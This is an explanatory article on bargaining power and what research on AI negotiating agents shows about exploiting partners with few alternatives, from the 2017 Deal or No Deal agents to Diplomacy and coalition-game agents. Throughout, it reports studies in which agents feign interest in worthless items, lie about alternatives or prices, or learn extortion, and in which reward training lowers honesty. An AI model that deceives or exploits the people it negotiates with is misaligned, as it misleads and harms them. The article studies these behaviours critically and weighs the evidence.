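# What AI negotiators and Diplomacy agents learned about exploiting partners with few alternatives

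## Bargaining power and what each side can do without a deal

Bargaining power is a negotiator's ability to get terms that the other side would rather not give. Much of it comes from what each side can do if the talks fail. For example, a tenant who has found no other flat will probably pay a rent increase that a tenant who has seen three others could refuse. Economists and sociologists had worked out the main ideas by the early 1960s. More recently, computer scientists have built agents that negotiate, including programs from 2017 that bargained over books, hats and balls, agents that play the board game Diplomacy, and language models that trade with rivals in simulated businesses. Some of these agents met partners who had no alternative deal. Whether the agents then demanded more, and whether they had learned to or been told to, are factual questions, but asking them properly requires some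 bargaining theory.

### No-deal value and dependence

A party's *no-deal value* is what it can expect to get if this negotiation fails. Negotiation textbooks call the option it would then turn to its BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, a term from *Getting to Yes* by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton. If a job candidate's BATNA is an offer from another firm, the no-deal value is what that offer is worth to the candidate, allowing for the chance that it falls through. For example, an alternative with an even chance of paying $100,000 or nothing is worth $50,000 (Kim, Pinkley and Fragale, 2005, *Power Dynamics in Negotiation*).

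Sebenius (2016) argues in *BATNAs in Negotiation* that every negotiator has a BATNA, because something always follows a refusal, even if it is unemployment or a prison term. People who say a negotiator "has no BATNA" therefore mean that the no-deal value is very low. Sebenius also warns against treating the alternative as wholly outside the relationship. A sole supplier and its indispensable customer will still face each other after a failed round, and the best alternative for one of them may be to keep refusing until the other runs short of money. The warning applies to any game of many rounds, where a player who turns down a deal will meet the same players again.

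The two sides' no-deal values set the range in which a deal is possible. In an example from the Ivey Business Journal, Joe is selling a ski condo and already has an offer of $450,000, while Betty would pay up to $500,000 before she bought elsewhere or did without. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. If Joe's outside offer were $500,000 and Betty could buy what she wanted elsewhere for $450,000, no price would work for both. Each side usually knows only its own end of the range.

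*Dependence* is how much a party would lose if a given partner refused to deal, that is, the value of the deal minus the party's no-deal value. The sociologist Richard Emerson made it the basis of a theory of power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He treated power as a property of a relationship, so calling someone powerful is close to meaningless without saying over whom. In his theory, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A offers and shrinks if B can get it elsewhere, though less so if the alternatives are difficult or expensive to use. A family that badly wants to build a house depends heavily on a lender if no one else will lend to them, and much less if several others in town will.

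Emerson distinguished having power from using it. One party's power over another becomes visible only when it demands something the other would otherwise resist. A lender with no competitors has power over its borrowers, even if it keeps charging the ordinary rate and doesn't exploit that power.

Emerson gave no exact formula for dependence and said only what raises or lowers it. Some later scholars proposed a ratio, the value of the deal divided by the value of the alternative. Kim and colleagues show why the ratio fails. One negotiator might value the deal at 110 and be able to get 100 elsewhere, while the other values it at 220 and could get 200. The ratio is 1.1 for both, so they count as equally powerful and should divide the total of 330 evenly. But each would then get 165, and the second negotiator would leave to get 200 elsewhere. Subtracting the alternative's value from the deal's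 value avoids this problem, which is a good reason to define dependence as a difference.

### How a low no-deal value changes the split

Emerson's principle indicates who has the advantage but not how much it is worth. To measure that, most of the later work on negotiating agents builds on the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should each expect to gain from bargaining. He measured each person's gain relative to having no deal, which counts as zero, and set conditions for a reasonable outcome. The two should not settle on a deal if another would be better for both. If their situations are mirror images, they should gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change the one they choose. And because satisfaction has no common unit, rescaling the numbers that represent one person's satisfaction should not change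 the outcome. Only the *Nash bargaining solution*, the outcome that maximizes the product of the two gains, meets all these conditions.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money and value the objects they own differently. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 by his own valuation and Jack gains 5 by his. Multiplying the two gains gives 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. If they can also pay each other in money, and each values money in proportion to its amount, both make the same money profit.

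The same holds when an agent and a partner divide a pie of 10 points that both value alike. Let *a* be the agent's no-deal value, *p* the partner's, and *s* the agent's share. The agent gains *s* − *a*, the partner gains 10 − *s* − *p*, and Nash's rule picks the *s* that makes

(*s* − *a*) × (10 − *s* − *p*)

as large as possible. The two gains always add up to 10 − *a* − *p*, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. So each side takes its no-deal value plus half of what is left, and the agent's share comes to 5 + (*a* − *p*)/2.

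| Agent's no-deal value | Partner's no-deal value | Left to divide | Agent gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

An agent that finds a better option, worth 4 instead of 2, gains a point. It gains the same amount if its own option stays at 2 but its partner's disappears. An agent therefore has as much reason to care about its partner's alternatives as about its own.

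Nash's rule can also be expressed in terms of Emerson's concept of dependence, using the same numbers. Suppose an even split is on the table. Each side's dependence is what it would lose if the other refused, which is 5 minus its no-deal value. If the partner's outside option disappears, the partner's dependence rises from 3 to 5 while the agent's stays at 3. If the agent finds a better option instead, the agent's dependence falls from 3 to 1 while the partner's stays at 3. In both cases the partner is more dependent by 2, and Nash's rule gives the agent half the pie plus half that difference.

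Nash's rule is one of several, and it idealises both parties as fully rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences. Kim and colleagues point to studies in which negotiators first covered each side's no-deal value, then divided the remainder in proportion to what each had brought to the deal. On their account, the two negotiators with 330 to share should get 120 and 210, whereas Nash's rule would give them 115 and 215.

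People also respond less to no-deal values than theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), human subjects bargained over a known sum, with no-deal payoffs that both sides could see and that changed at random from game to game. The subjects reacted only about half as strongly as predicted to changes in their own no-deal payoff and in their opponent's. Risk aversion could not account for this, but a simple model in which people care about the other side's payoff could. In the example with the pie of 10, the loss of the partner's option would then be worth about half a point to the agent instead of a whole one. An agent that takes the full point is only following the standard theory, but it bargains harder than the people in this experiment did.

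### Four moves that often go under one name

Writers on negotiating agents often use "exploitation" or "manipulation" for at least four different hard bargaining moves. All of them can occur when a job candidate negotiates pay with an employer.

The candidate might insist on a company car that she has no use for, then give it up in return for a higher salary. This is *feigned interest*, pretending to want something worthless to oneself in order to concede it later. It deceives the other side about what she wants but leaves both sides' alternatives unchanged.

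A negotiator might also mention an offer from another firm that does not exist. This is *lying about one's own alternatives*. If a partner in the pie of 10 believes that the agent's no-deal value is 4 when it is 2, the agent gets 6 points, just as it would if the value really were 4. But if the agent claims a no-deal value of 9, a partner who believes it and can get 2 elsewhere will leave, because 10 points cannot cover both. Kim and colleagues expect distrustful negotiators to suspect exaggeration and discount such claims, even when they are true.

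Suppose instead she learns that the only other finalist has withdrawn and the project starts on Monday, so she asks for more money. She is *exploiting dependence*, which means demanding better terms because the partner's no-deal value is low. Everything she says may be true, and the term doesn't imply that her demand is right or wrong. Nash counted outcomes of this type among "fair bargains", although someone who has paid more for lack of an alternative may disagree.

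Finally, she might have created the employer's predicament herself, like the candidate in Kim and colleagues who dissuades others from applying. This is *creating dependence*: acting in a way that lowers the partner's no-deal value or makes the partner need the agent. It can involve deception, as when she makes up a hiring freeze, but she could also discourage the other applicants by telling them truthfully about the long hours. Few people would object to a milder example, a candidate who takes evening classes and becomes harder to replace, which Kim and colleagues also list as a way to change a power relationship.

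Making the other side more dependent on an agreement can be very profitable, even when done honestly. The Ivey Business Journal describes a consumer goods company that hoped to get a little over $7 million for a weak division. The two likely buyers were bitter rivals in other markets. The seller made sure each knew the other was looking, so walking away meant letting a rival get the division. It sold for $45 million.

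Emerson counted forming coalitions among the ways weaker parties restore the balance of power. For example, workers who join a union and bargain together take away the employer's option of hiring one in place of another. This lowers the employer's no-deal value, so strictly speaking the union has created dependence. But many alliances do not make anyone's alternatives worse, such as when two players agree to help each other because both gain. An agent's skill at finding allies is therefore not evidence that it exploits partners with few alternatives.

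Nash's idealised assumptions help separate the four moves. If each side knows the other's preferences and options, feigned interest and invented offers cannot work. Nash also assumed that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which rules out worsening the partner's alternatives. Exploiting a partner's dependence breaks none of these assumptions and works best when the parties know everything about each other, so an agent trained never to say anything false could still do it thoroughly.

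An agent that gets 6 points out of 10 in an experiment may have had a good alternative to the deal, lied about having one, pressed a partner that had none, or bargained better. Its share alone isn't enough to tell which. Some studies now record conduct as well as outcomes. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate cases from business-school courses and found lie rates ranging from single or low double digits for xAI's models to about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. But to detect whether an agent exploits a partner's dependence, an experimenter has to change the partner's no-deal value, hold everything else constant, and see whether the agent's demands change.

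### Learned, built in or asked for

AI agents acquire their bargaining habits in several ways. *Imitation training* teaches a model to reproduce what people said or did in recorded data, such as negotiation transcripts. *Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error to raise a numerical score, such as the points it wins in each deal. *Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which agents practise against copies or versions of themselves, so they don't need a human partner. A language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text, can also negotiate without special training if a prompt describes the situation and the task.

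An agent can learn to exploit a partner's dependence without anyone explaining dependence to it. Emerson described two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmate until a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. He predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, even if none of the children understood what was happening, because A would find B agreeing to more and more. Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect. If high demands succeed more often against partners with poor alternatives, and the agent can detect signs of which partners these are, training it to score points will favour high demands against them.

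At the other extreme, the designers may have written the behaviour in. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) used agents that had learned to choose moves in Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which players make deals before they move. The agents had learned by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers froze that learning and added a negotiating procedure of their own design. It simulates how the game might go under various deals and chooses among them with the Nash bargaining solution, which takes into account how well each side would do without a deal. The agents therefore consider a partner's alternatives without having learned that doing so helps them.

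Where a behaviour came from affects where else it is likely to appear. A behaviour that designers built in will appear in other systems with the same design. One learned by imitation reflects the people in the training data, who may have been rather gentle with weak partners if they resembled the subjects of Anbarci and Feltovich. One learned through reinforcement learning reflects what the score rewarded, and it could reappear wherever developers train on a similar score, whether or not anyone wants it. An agent trained only through self-play may have learned what works against versions of itself and little about people.

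Prompts are harder to classify. If a prompt tells a language model that the supplier has no other customer and that the model should use this to force the price down, a low price shows that the model can follow the instruction, but it is poor evidence of what the model would do unasked. Many prompts only set a goal, such as the highest possible profit, and mention the supplier's predicament as background information. If the model then raises its demands, it has chosen its own way to pursue the goal it was given, and a fair account of the experiment has to report both the goal and the choice.

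## Deal or No Deal: agents trained to bargain over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to bargain in everyday English without a prompt telling them how. The agents learned from transcripts of people bargaining and from the points they won. Some claimed items that were worthless to them and later gave them up, which the researchers called deception. Other researchers have reused the bargaining game since, most recently in August 2026.

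### The game and the training

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide it. Each has a private list of item values that makes the whole pool worth 10 points to that player. Every item has value to at least one player and some have value to both, so they cannot both score 10. The players exchange free-form messages until one marks the deal as done, and then each separately records who gets what. If the two records conflict, both score 0. After ten turns they may give up without a deal, in which case both score 0. Each player's no-deal value is therefore 0, and both know this.

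Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played the game with each other in 5,808 dialogues and reached a deal in 80.1% of them. Lewis and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict the next word of a dialogue from one player's values and the conversation so far. This imitation training made the network fluent in English but too ready to compromise. Because the network learned to predict both players' words, it could also stand in for a human partner.

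The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with one copy of the imitation model bargaining with a second copy in 4,086 simulated conversations. The training algorithm made the first copy's messages more likely when it scored above its running average and less likely when it scored below. The second copy stayed fixed because, when both copies learned, their language drifted away from English. The researchers also added a round of imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning to preserve the learning copy's English.

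The researchers also had some agents plan ahead using *rollouts*. Before each turn, the agent drafts 10 candidate messages. For each one, it simulates the rest of the conversation 5 times, writing both players' lines, and averages the points it would win. It then sends the message with the highest average. Rollouts need no further training, so they could be added to either the plain imitation model or the one trained with reinforcement learning.

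### Results against the simulated partner and against people

The researchers tested four agents, first against the imitation model and then against Mechanical Turk workers who thought they were talking to another person. In the table, the agent's points come first and its partner's second. A failed negotiation counts as 0 points, except in the last column, which includes only completed deals.

| Agent | Points against imitation model | Deals reached | Points against people | Deals reached | Points against people, completed deals |
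|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 to 7.6 |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 to 7.5 |
| With rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 to 7.4 |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 to 7.1 |

The agent with both additions scored nearly twice as many points as the imitation agent and almost always reached a deal. It also outscored people, 4.6 to 4.2, but more than four in ten of those negotiations failed. The plain imitation agent had averaged 4.7 points against people, who averaged 5.8. Hard bargaining therefore left people with 1.6 fewer points on average without raising the agent's own score.

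Most of that loss came from failed talks. In completed deals, people got 7.1 points with the hard bargainer and 7.6 with the imitation agent. If they had accepted the hard bargainer's terms as often as they made deals with the imitation agent, they would have averaged about 5.4 points across all talks, and the hard bargainer about 6.1. By this estimate, worse terms explain about a quarter of the loss and failed talks explain the rest. The estimate is rough because the talks that failed were probably harder to settle.

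In negotiations with humans, the two agents trained with reinforcement learning outperformed the imitation agent, as Lewis and colleagues wrote, but only in completed deals. Over all negotiations, they averaged 4.3 and 4.6 points, slightly below the imitation agent's 4.7. The agent with rollouts but no reinforcement learning did best against people, averaging 5.2 points for itself and 5.4 for its partners.

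The aggressive agents often rephrased the same demand every turn. The imitation model tended to give in to this, but many people took 0 points instead. Rollouts made this problem worse in one respect, because an agent that uses the imitation model to plan is planning for a partner as compliant as that model. Some of the agents' messages also began with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. The researchers suspected that the agents learned this because messages that begin with "I agree" often come just before the end of the human transcripts.

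The pay may also have made people more willing to refuse poor deals. Workers who supplied the original transcripts earned 15 cents a dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximal score. If the tests paid the same way, a person who refused a poor deal lost points but no money, and had the satisfaction of turning down an annoying partner. No deal may then have been worth more to these people than the 0 points it earned under the rules.

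### The dialogue behind "learnt to deceive"

The paper's example of deception comes from the agent with both reinforcement learning and rollouts. In that example, only the hats were worth anything to the agent.

| Items | Worth to agent, each | Worth to person, each | Who gets them under the agent's first offer | Who gets them in the final deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 books | 0 | 1 | Agent | Person |
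| 2 hats | 5 | 2 | Agent | Agent |
| 1 ball | 0 | 2 | Person | Person |
| **Points, agent to person** | | | **10 to 2** | **10 to 6** |

The agent opened by offering the ball in return for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball was "not going to give me anything". The agent then wrote that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest, and the person agreed. The agent appeared to compromise by giving up the books, but it still got all 10 of its points.

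The agent asked for the books but never said they were worth anything to it. The person did say something false, since the ball was worth 2 points to them, although they may just have meant that it wasn't enough. The agent's opening counts as feigned interest if it asked for the books in order to give them up later, but we can't tell from the transcript alone whether it did.

The agent could well have reached the same division honestly, by asking for the hats and offering the rest at once. That would have given the person 6 points, instead of 0 from no deal. The person might have held out for one hat, which would have meant 5 points for the agent and 8 for the person. Asking for the books first may have made this less likely, because the second offer then looked like a big improvement, from 2 points to 6.

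In another dialogue in the same paper, the agent got the same score, 10 to 6, without the feint. The book was worth 6 to the agent, the hat 4 and the three balls nothing. It opened by offering the balls in return for the book and the hat, which was the division it wanted. The person asked for the book, the agent repeated its demand, and the person gave way. This was a different person with different values, so the dialogue doesn't prove that honesty would have worked in the first case. Testing that would require giving many people the same values, having the agent claim the books with half of them and open honestly with the other half, and comparing the deals. Lewis and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

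They nonetheless concluded that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". They cite "numerous cases" of feigned interest, but give no rate and don't say how often the imitation agent or the human players did the same. These comparisons matter because the score gave the agent no reason to avoid asking for worthless items. It won 10 points for the two hats whether or not it also got the books. The agent would therefore demand books by chance in some games, and later drop some of those demands, without any plan.

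The researchers' interpretation is also plausible. If asking for the books makes the simulated partner more likely to hand over the hats later, rollouts would favour that message because it leads to more points on average. As the researchers point out, people in the transcripts were generally honest, so pure imitation would seldom produce a deceptive message, whereas a search for points could. But "learnt" would be an awkward word for a tactic that arose this way, because the designers wrote the search procedure themselves. Without separate counts for each agent, nobody can tell whether the feint came from reinforcement learning, the search or the transcripts.

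In a third dialogue, the agent claimed the books and the hats, later let the person have all three books, and won 7 points to the person's 6. This looks like the same trick, but each book was worth a point to the agent, so the concession was real. Such cases are easy to miscount because only the private values show the difference. The researchers had every player's values on file, so it would have been fairly easy to calculate how often agents used the trick.

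Later accounts made the claim stronger. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes a "deceptive plan" to feign interest and then pretend to compromise, and presents it as a way to gain an advantage. The agent may have had something like a plan, since it simulated how conversations would end. But the original study did not show that feigning interest earned the agent more points than honesty would have.

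### What equal no-deal values rule out

Feigned interest is the only one of the four bargaining moves described earlier that this game could reveal. Lying about alternatives was pointless, because the rules gave every agent the same no-deal value and every agent knew it. An agent also couldn't make its partner more dependent on it, because there was no third player to scare off and no later round in which the partner might need it more.

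It is less clear that the agent exploited its partner's dependence on a deal. Both players needed a deal, and the agent outscored its partner 8.3 to 4.2. But the partner's no-deal value was 0 in every game, so the experiment could not show whether the agent would have demanded less from a partner with a better alternative.

The imitation model could also accept a bad deal that it did not depend on. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a game between an imitation model and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The hat was worth 7 points to the imitation model, each ball 1 and the books nothing, yet the model agreed to take just the two books. It would have lost nothing by refusing, so its dependence on that deal was zero by the definition used here. The other agent had learned to exploit the model's tendency to accept offers.

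### Later tests with human partners

Some early follow-up work tried to stop reinforcement learning from degrading the agents' English. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017), by two of the original researchers, separated what a message means from how it is worded. The agents could then improve their decisions through self-play without drifting away from human language, and they scored more points.

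*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) separated strategy from wording more sharply. One part of the agent chose a simple move, such as proposing a particular split, and another picked a suitable sentence that people had written. Reinforcement learning changed only the choice of moves. The agent sounded more human but was no less stubborn. When its reward was its own points, it learned to insist on its offer. People reached a deal with it only 38% of the time, compared with 33% for a version trained word by word and 78% for pairs of people. The wording therefore wasn't the main problem. The researchers blamed the simulated partner used in training, which often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas real people got annoyed.

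Another agent was rewarded for keeping the two sides' points close together. Its word-by-word version reached deals with 79% of people and averaged 5.7 points for itself and 5.9 for its partners. The version rewarded for its own points averaged 2.9, about half as much. None of these agents used rollouts or mixed imitation training into reinforcement learning, which may be one reason the selfish versions did worse than the 2017 agents.

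Chawla and colleagues kept the selfish reward but changed the practice partner. They first trained a selfish agent in the standard way, against an imitation model, and then trained a new agent against that one. Any conversation that reached 20 messages ended with 0 points for both agents, so the new agent often scored 0 because neither side gave way. About 100 people then played against each agent.

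| Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |

How hard an agent pressed people depended heavily on the partner it had practised with. Both agents were trained only to maximize their own points, but the one that practised against a tougher partner failed to reach a deal half as often, and people scored about a point and a half more against it. Its own score was slightly higher than the standard agent's, but the difference was not statistically significant. In completed deals it took slightly less, 6.54 points instead of 6.96.

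In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, trained it further on the dialogues with above-average scores, and repeated this up to ten times. In most of the experiments the model saw no human games. Its average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, almost entirely because the share of games ending in a deal rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. In games that ended in a deal, its score against people did not rise with training. It had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but apparently not much about tactics. People in these tests earned 20 cents a point, so walking away lost them money.

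Training also reduced the share of this model's messages that contained a false or inconsistent statement, from 27% to 6% when it played itself. Liao and colleagues contrast this with the deception reported in 2017, but the two findings are compatible because their count covered only lies about an item's value, impossible proposals and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed. A player can feign interest in books it has no use for by asking for them, which is none of these things, so the count could have missed that kind of deception.

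### Newer language models

More recent studies measure deception more systematically, but the results depend on the measure. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on this game and three other tasks. Another language model judged about 40% of the messages in Deal or No Deal deceptive, the highest share of the four tasks. But the game scored lowest when the researchers measured how far a trusting listener's beliefs ended up from the truth. They think most of the models played it too literally and too badly to sustain a deception.

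They also varied the prompt. Telling the models to deceive made them much more misleading in this game, but telling them to maximize their own points made them less misleading than by default. Pursuing points therefore does not always lead to deception. However, a prompt influences a model much less than thousands of rounds of training, and the models tested, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, are now old.

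Stronger models still do worse with unfamiliar partners than with the ones they practiced against. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, August 2026) trained a version of the language model Qwen 3.5 on Deal or No Deal against a fixed copy of the same model. It reached a deal with that partner 89.7% of the time, but only 59.6% of the time with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro and 56.3% with a copy of itself. No people took part, so human annoyance can't fully explain the gap. An agent trained against one fixed partner also becomes too specialized to bargain well with other machines.

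To fix this, Wang and colleagues trained both sides together, each for its own points. They kept training stable by sometimes using earlier versions of each agent as partners and by updating the two sides at different rates. The resulting agents reached deals with DeepSeek V4 Pro 98.4% and 92.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that the agents did not do this by conceding too much, because their average points, counting failures as 0, were also higher. They measured only deals and points for this game, so it is unclear whether the agents feigned interest.

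Specialization is not inevitable. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a mid-sized model trained to bargain over prices captured more than twice the share of the available gain that much larger models did. It still did well against stronger opponents it had not met in training and against hostile ones. Wang and colleagues list this study among those that train against a fixed partner, so either price bargaining is easier to generalize from or something else in the training helped.

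Reinforcement learning can also teach a milder form of concession. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that small models trained on several negotiation tasks became more selective about what they conceded, protecting what mattered most to them and giving up what mattered least. The models learned many of their bargaining moves through imitation, then learned when to use them through reinforcement learning. Giving up a low-priority item is ordinary good bargaining and doesn't require pretending to have wanted it.

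Negotiators can still lie when price is the only issue, even though there are no worthless items to pretend to want. Zhu and colleagues found that models often lied more when negotiating over one issue than over several. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% with several issues to 50.4% with one, and o4-mini's from 6.4% to 46.8%. The researchers suggest that arguments about price tend to rest on claims the other side cannot check, such as costs or quotes from elsewhere.

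In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to maximize its profit in such price negotiations. Each side had a limit, the worst price it should accept. In the paper's main example, the limit is the price available on the open market, so a seller who lies about it is lying about its alternatives. Training raised the model's profit and lowered its honesty, though the reward included nothing about deception. On a scale from 0 to 4, scored by another language model, honesty fell by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers.

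One trained seller even pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the untrained buyer, which would have done better with no deal. The buyer resembled the compliant partner of 2017, except that it lost money. The seller did not rely mainly on words to get high prices. Prices stayed high when the researchers removed the messages and left only the numerical offers, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5% in one condition.

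Before any such training, current models made poor use of what they knew about the other side. Miceli-Barone and colleagues told one party both sides' limits and left the other to guess, and in all five models tested, the party that had to guess got the better price. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, a buyer who didn't know the seller's limit took about 70% of the gain from the trade. Uninformed parties usually opened with demands beyond what the other could accept, while informed ones opened more softly and conceded more. The models were playing against copies of themselves, and the smaller model used for training did not show the effect.

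## Self-taught agents in coalition games and in Diplomacy without conversation

In Deal or No Deal, refusing a partner always meant getting nothing. With three or more players, a player who refuses one partner may find another, so no-deal values can differ between players. In 2020, DeepMind researchers published two studies of agents that learned small games of this kind by trial and error. Other agents learned Diplomacy, where players need each other's help but only one can win. The Diplomacy agents in this section play in silence or exchange standard contracts.

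### Players that others cannot do without

In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained agents on *weighted voting games*. Each player has a weight, and a team wins a reward if its members' weights add up to at least a fixed quota. The members must agree on how to split the reward, and everyone outside the team gets nothing. Parties forming a coalition government face a similar problem, with their seats in parliament as weights.

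The usual measure of a player's strength in such games is the *Shapley value*. When the players join a team one at a time, one of them turns it from a losing team into a winning one. A player's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that player does this.

In an example from the study, three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats, and a government needs 50. Any two parties have enough seats, so the second to join always brings the coalition past 50. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. The party with 2 seats is as strong as the others because it has as many ways to form a government.

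Now suppose that parties A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 seats and that a government needs 51. A can govern with either of the others, but B and C together fall one seat short.

| Order of joining | Party that makes the difference |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A's Shapley value is 4/6, and B's and C's are 1/6 each. B depends on A much more than A depends on B, because A can turn to C if they fail to agree, while B has nobody else to turn to.

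Bachrach and colleagues had agents play in groups of five under two sets of rules. In Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen player proposes a team and a split, and the game ends if everyone on the team accepts. If anyone refuses, there is a fixed chance that the game ends and everyone gets nothing. Otherwise a new proposer gets a turn. In Team Patches, players move around a grid, gather on coloured patches and state the share they demand. The first group with enough weight and compatible demands wins. Agreements are binding in both games. The agents practised for 500,000 games, with their own winnings as the only reward and no human games to imitate.

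When the agents then played with new combinations of weights, their average shares were mostly close to their Shapley values. Without being taught about bargaining power, they had learned to get larger shares when others needed them more.

This doesn't necessarily mean that they drove harder bargains with weak partners, because a player's average share depends on how often it is on the winning team as well as on the terms it gets there. In the example with A, B and C, suppose every team splits the reward evenly and A joins B half the time and C half the time. A would average one half and the others one quarter each, though A never took more than an equal share. To average two thirds, A would have to take two thirds of every deal.

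In games where some players were much stronger than others, the agents' shares were also more equal than Shapley values predict, though strong players still got more. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers gave the agents everyone's Shapley value, so it wasn't caused by a failure to work out who was strong. Bachrach and colleagues suspect the training is the cause, because each agent has to find a good strategy while the other four keep changing theirs. Some preference for even splits would also fit the results.

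The rules of Propose-Accept may be less to blame. The researchers worked out what fully rational players would get in a version with ten rounds, two players of weight 0.4, three of weight 0.2 and a quota of 1. Each strong player would get about 31.5% of the reward, slightly more than its Shapley value of 30%, so in this case, at least, rational play would make the shares less equal.

A hand-written bot that based its offers and replies on Shapley values, which define a theoretically fair share for each player, averaged 18.5% of the reward, while a trained agent in the same position averaged 20.3%. The bot accepted an offer of exactly its fair share only half the time, so a better-tuned one might have done as well as the trained agent.

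In Team Patches, the weaker players depended on the player with the highest weight only if waiting for it was worthwhile. When the researchers started that player further from the patches, its share fell sharply, because the others had time to form a team without it.

### Alliances that leave one player out

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied games in which one player's gain is always someone else's loss. Two players can often gain at a third's expense by working together, but without a binding agreement, each may be tempted to let the other down or afraid that the other will. The researchers called this an *alliance dilemma* and found one in 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games.

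The main example is a game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, and on every turn a player must either give one of its chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever ends up with the most chips wins 1 point, and players who tie for first share it. If everyone throws their chips away, all three get a third of a point. Two players who swap chips get half a point each and leave the third with nothing. But a player who receives a chip and gives none back does even better.

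Agents trained by reinforcement learning soon discarded all their chips. When the researchers replaced one agent with a bot that copied another agent's gifts, that other agent learned to give, which showed that the agents could learn to cooperate. But they could not learn to return gifts on their own.

Hughes and colleagues then let agents offer each other contracts that specified one action for each side. If two agents offered the same contract, the game enforced it. Two agents that could sign contracts reliably shut out a third that could not. When all three could, they competed to sign contracts, and those that signed more tended to collect more chips.

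Contracts also worked when agents lost a point for breaking them, but learning to use them was harder. Early in training, agents acted almost at random, so they broke most of their contracts and learned to avoid signing any. The researchers therefore had to push agents into contracts until they learned to keep them. The agents then formed two-player alliances but gave fewer gifts than under binding contracts, probably because some agents still broke theirs.

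The player left out of a Gifting alliance does badly, but this isn't exploitation in the sense used here. The allies don't deal with it at all, rather than using its lack of alternatives to impose worse terms. The contracts also swap one action for one action, so an agent that badly needs an ally can't easily offer better terms.

Other self-taught agents did learn to impose unequal terms. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes two systems that were designed to influence how their opponents learn. Both played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. One system, LOLA, learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the other player betrays it. The other, M-FOS, learned extortion without having seen it before,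 about a decade after theorists described the strategy. An extortionist limits its betrayals so that its opponent still gains from cooperating, but gains less than the extortionist does. The opponent's alternative is mutual betrayal, which is worse for it, so extortion exploits a low no-deal value.

### Why weak powers in Diplomacy need their neighbours

Diplomacy is a more demanding test because a player's alternatives change every turn. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain *supply centres*. Each power starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and gains or loses units as its number of centres changes. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright, but experienced players often stop each other from reaching 18 and agree to a draw.

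Every turn, each player orders each unit to hold, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water or support another unit, which can belong to any player. An attack on an occupied province fails if the two sides are equally strong, and each supporting unit adds one to the strength of the side it helps. An army without support therefore can't dislodge another army, but an army with one supporter dislodges a defender that has none.

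A large power can support its units with others of its own. A power with one unit left cannot capture any defended province by itself, and any neighbour that attacks with two units can destroy it. If another neighbour supports its defence, the strengths are two against two and it survives. That neighbour could demand a lot in return, such as help in attacking a third power. If two neighbours each want the weak power as a buffer against the other, it can play them off against each other. Its dependence on each neighbour therefore varies with its own size and with who else has a reason to help.

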